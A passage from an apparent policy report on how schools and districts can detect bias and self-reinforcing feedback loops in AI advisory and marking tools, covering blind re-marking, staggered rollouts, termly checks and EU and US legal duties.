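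Comparing averages is more informative than counting "inaccurate" expectations, because the count depends on an arbitrary cut-off. In the German study, halving the cut-off from one standard deviation to half of one doubled the share of expectations counted as inaccurate to about 60%.

Residuals can also make accurate teachers look biased, both because teachers notice things that tests miss and because, as Gentrup and colleagues caution, the tests contain errors. These errors matter most when groups differ in achievement. Suppose one group is truly 0.5 SD behind, and measurement error accounts for 20% of the variation in scores. The rule will correct for only about 80% of the real difference, so teachers who judge everyone perfectly will seem to underrate that group by 0.1 SD, five times the shift in expectations in the central case.

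This false difference should stay about the same from year to year, so a district learns more from how residuals change when schools adopt a tool than from the residuals themselves. The district can also average several tests to reduce the error.

In high schools, researchers can account for some unmeasured traits by comparing two teachers' opinions of the same student, as Papageorge and colleagues did. That method fails if both teachers see the same risk score, because any error in the score affects both opinions and researchers would mistake it for a real trait of the student.

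The residual method requires a file that links each student's ratings, test scores and group membership. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires a parent's consent before a school discloses identifiable records. One exception covers some studies done on a school's behalf, but an outside researcher usually needs a written agreement to use it. A district's own staff can often do the analysis without sharing any names.

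### Comparing teachers' marks with blind marks

To detect biased marking, a district can have a second teacher mark the same work without seeing names, then compare the two marks by group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark from the class teacher | 60 | 68 |
| Average blind mark | 62 | 66 |
| Difference | −2 | +2 |

The gap between the groups is four points in the blind marks and eight in the class teachers' marks. Perceptual bias may therefore account for the extra four points.

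Papageorge and colleagues cite two studies that used this kind of evidence. In Israel, Lavy and Sand compared students' scores on blind and non-blind exams to identify primary teachers who favoured boys. In France, Terrier found that gender bias in grading had similar effects on students' short-run achievement and the courses they took later.

Comparing ordinary grades with a separate exam is a less reliable way to detect biased marking than re-marking the same work. Grades may include homework and participation, which an exam does not measure, and some students do worse under time pressure. If these differences vary by group, they will look like biased marking. Even re-marking isn't perfectly blind, since handwriting or subject matter can suggest who wrote an essay.

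The district also can't tell from a difference between the marks whether AI caused it, because teachers were biased before they had AI. To isolate the tool's effect, the district can show AI-suggested marks to a random half of the class teachers. If the gap between teachers' marks and blind marks is wider in that half, the suggestions probably widened it.

When two markers' scores correlate at 0.8, a simple comparison of two groups of students needs about 630 pieces of work from each group to detect a bias of 0.1 standard deviations. Testing whether AI suggestions changed the bias by that much needs about 1,260 pieces from each group marked with the suggestions and another 1,260 from each group marked without them. A district could manage this, but a single school would have to pool several years of work or settle for detecting only large biases.

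### Random and staggered introduction

A district that can't give a tool to every school at once can choose the order by lottery, then compare the schools that have started with those still waiting. If heads choose the order, the most enthusiastic schools may all go first, and a wider gap in those schools may reflect whatever made them eager to adopt the tool.

Compounding makes the effect harder to measure when schools start using the tool at different times. In the high case, the gap grows by 0.020 SD in a school's first year and by another 0.010 SD in its second. If a researcher compares a school that has just started with one that started a year earlier, the difference in growth is 0.010 SD, half the true first-year effect. Researchers should therefore compare new users only with schools that have not yet started, and the last schools to start need to wait long enough for the comparison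 to cover several years.

A district can randomly choose which schools get a safeguard first, such as hiding forecasts for the first month or removing group labels. This avoids randomly giving some schools advice known to be skewed, which would be hard to defend. If the safeguard narrows the gap, the advice was probably contributing to it, and the remaining schools can then adopt the safeguard.

Course placement is a more sensitive outcome than test scores. If a course admits about half of a group's students and skewed advice reduces that by 40 per 1,000, detecting the change would take roughly 20,000 students in the same four sets, before allowing for differences between schools. Detecting the central case with test scores would take 14 million students.

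Researchers can compare students just above and just below a risk-score threshold without needing a lottery. However, even with about 215,000 students, Wisconsin's evaluation could not rule out either no effect or a large benefit. A false alarm is likely if staff can move students across the threshold or if another programme uses the same one. Researchers can check for this by looking for an unusual number of students just to one side of the threshold and for sudden differences in earlier grades between the two sides.

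These designs need test scores that neither the tool nor the class teacher can influence. They also need the exact date each school began using the tool, because a licence bought in August may go unused until spring. The main limit is small groups, since a district with 200 students per group cannot detect any plausible effect on their scores.

### Tracing old advice into new advice

The simplest test of the return path is to run the tool twice on a copy of a student's file, changing only last year's advice. Suppose Maya's file contains last year's forecast of 400, and the tool now forecasts 450. The school changes the old forecast to 500, leaves everything else alone, and gets a new forecast of 470. Raising the old forecast by 100 points raised the new one by 20, so the carry-over through the file is 0.2.

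The same test works for AI-written reports. The school replaces a sentence such as "struggles with grade-level maths" with a neutral one and checks whether the tool's next plan changes. The school needs to run each version several times to rule out chance.

A tool's earlier advice can influence its later advice indirectly, through a teacher's grades or placement in a lower course. To detect this, researchers can test whether last year's advice predicts this year's among students with the same externally marked test scores. If two students both scored 500 in June, but the tool had forecast 400 for one and 500 for the other, their new forecasts should be similar. A consistent difference across such pairs suggests that the old error is still affecting the forecasts.

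Low forecasts two years in a row may also reflect something real about the student. A student who is often absent can get them because the tool accounts for her attendance correctly both times. Errors in the test have the same effect, since the older forecast may contain true information that one exam missed. Adding attendance and several test scores to the comparison reduces this problem but will not eliminate it.

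Language models offer a better test because their answers vary by chance. The district can save the advice a teacher saw, then generate several more versions from the same student's file. If the teacher's version was unusually pessimistic compared with the others, the difference is due to chance, not to anything about the student. If students whose teachers saw these pessimistic versions also get worse advice the following year, the system or the people using it must have passed the pessimism on. This test would need many students because the chance differences may be small. No one appears to have tried it in a school.

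All of these tests depend on records that schools may not keep. A district needs to keep the tool's inputs, outputs and model version for at least two school years, along with a note of which text in a report came from AI. Privacy law may limit how long it can keep them, because holding a child's data for longer than necessary is a risk. Replacing names with codes and deleting the records once the test is finished would reduce that risk.

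### Checks for each term

Most schools will never run a trial, but they can look for warning signs every term.

| Check | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Run 35 pairs of invented records | Advice favours the same group as last time | The marker indicates a real need |
| Count the drafts that teachers pass on unchanged | The share is much higher for one group | That group's drafts are better |
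| Compare flags with recent test results | Students stay flagged after their scores recover | Attendance is still poor |
| Search new reports for last year's AI text | Old phrases return without new evidence | The student has a lasting need |
| Compare courses with external test scores | One group is more often in a lower course than its scores suggest | Families chose differently |
| Re-mark some work without names | Class teachers mark one group below the blind marks | The markers read the criteria differently |

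A school that runs six checks in each of three terms makes 18 checks a year. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60%. A single warning sign is therefore a reason to look more closely. The same sign in two consecutive terms is much harder to dismiss, because the chance of a given check raising a false alarm both times is only 1 in 400.

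Small schools will miss most problems in their own data. With 12 students in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.8 SD to be statistically significant. US states also commonly omit groups below a minimum size, often between 10 and 30 students, from public results, so parents and journalists can't look for the pattern either. The first check is the most useful one for a small school because it uses invented records and doesn't depend on how many students the school has.

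Some signs justify action without any statistics. If old AI text keeps reappearing in the tool's inputs as though it were new evidence, the school can delete it the same day.

### Who has to monitor

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat tools as high-risk under the EU's AI Act if they place students in courses, contribute to final grades or recommend special-education placements. Tools that track progress and give teachers insights generally are not high-risk, and neither are tools that only give feedback during learning. The classification can depend on how teachers use a tool's output. For example, an assistant that writes reports at the end of each unit is high-risk if teachers use the reports to help decide final grades.

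A dashboard could lower a teacher's expectations all year and still fall outside the strictest rules because it doesn't decide any grade or placement.

An amending law of July 2026 also delayed those rules for high-risk education systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that suppliers can keep selling a system already on the market by then without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems intended for public authorities, which would probably include many state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

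Once the rules apply, schools will share responsibility with suppliers. *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor how it operates and to assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the supplier and the authorities and stop using it. They must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

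Organisations must keep the system's logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short to detect the loop, because a school that deletes its autumn logs in spring cannot compare one year's advice with the next.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk of what the provision calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This wording does not clearly cover a model that no longer learns after release but can still receive its own old reports as input from a student's file.

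The amended Act makes bias testing easier for schools, but Orrick confirms that the amendment creates no obligation to test. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that developers of high-risk systems must already detect and correct certain biases. It now also allows schools and other users to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find bias. They must first consider whether synthetic or anonymised data would do, which is another reason to audit with invented records. Family income is not legally classed as sensitive data, but ordinary privacy rules still apply to it.

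In the United States, civil-rights law is the main federal constraint. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 prohibits discrimination by disability. A school remains responsible under these laws when it acts on a tool's recommendation, but neither law requires a paired audit or any other test for biased advice. FERPA, which protects student records, doesn't require schools to look for bias either.

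State rules vary and are changing. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that treated AI used in important education decisions as high-risk, then postponed it in 2025, so a district there needs to check which version applies and when it takes effect. Districts elsewhere can use their contracts to require, for example, that suppliers announce model updates, keep earlier versions available for testing and store logs for two school years.
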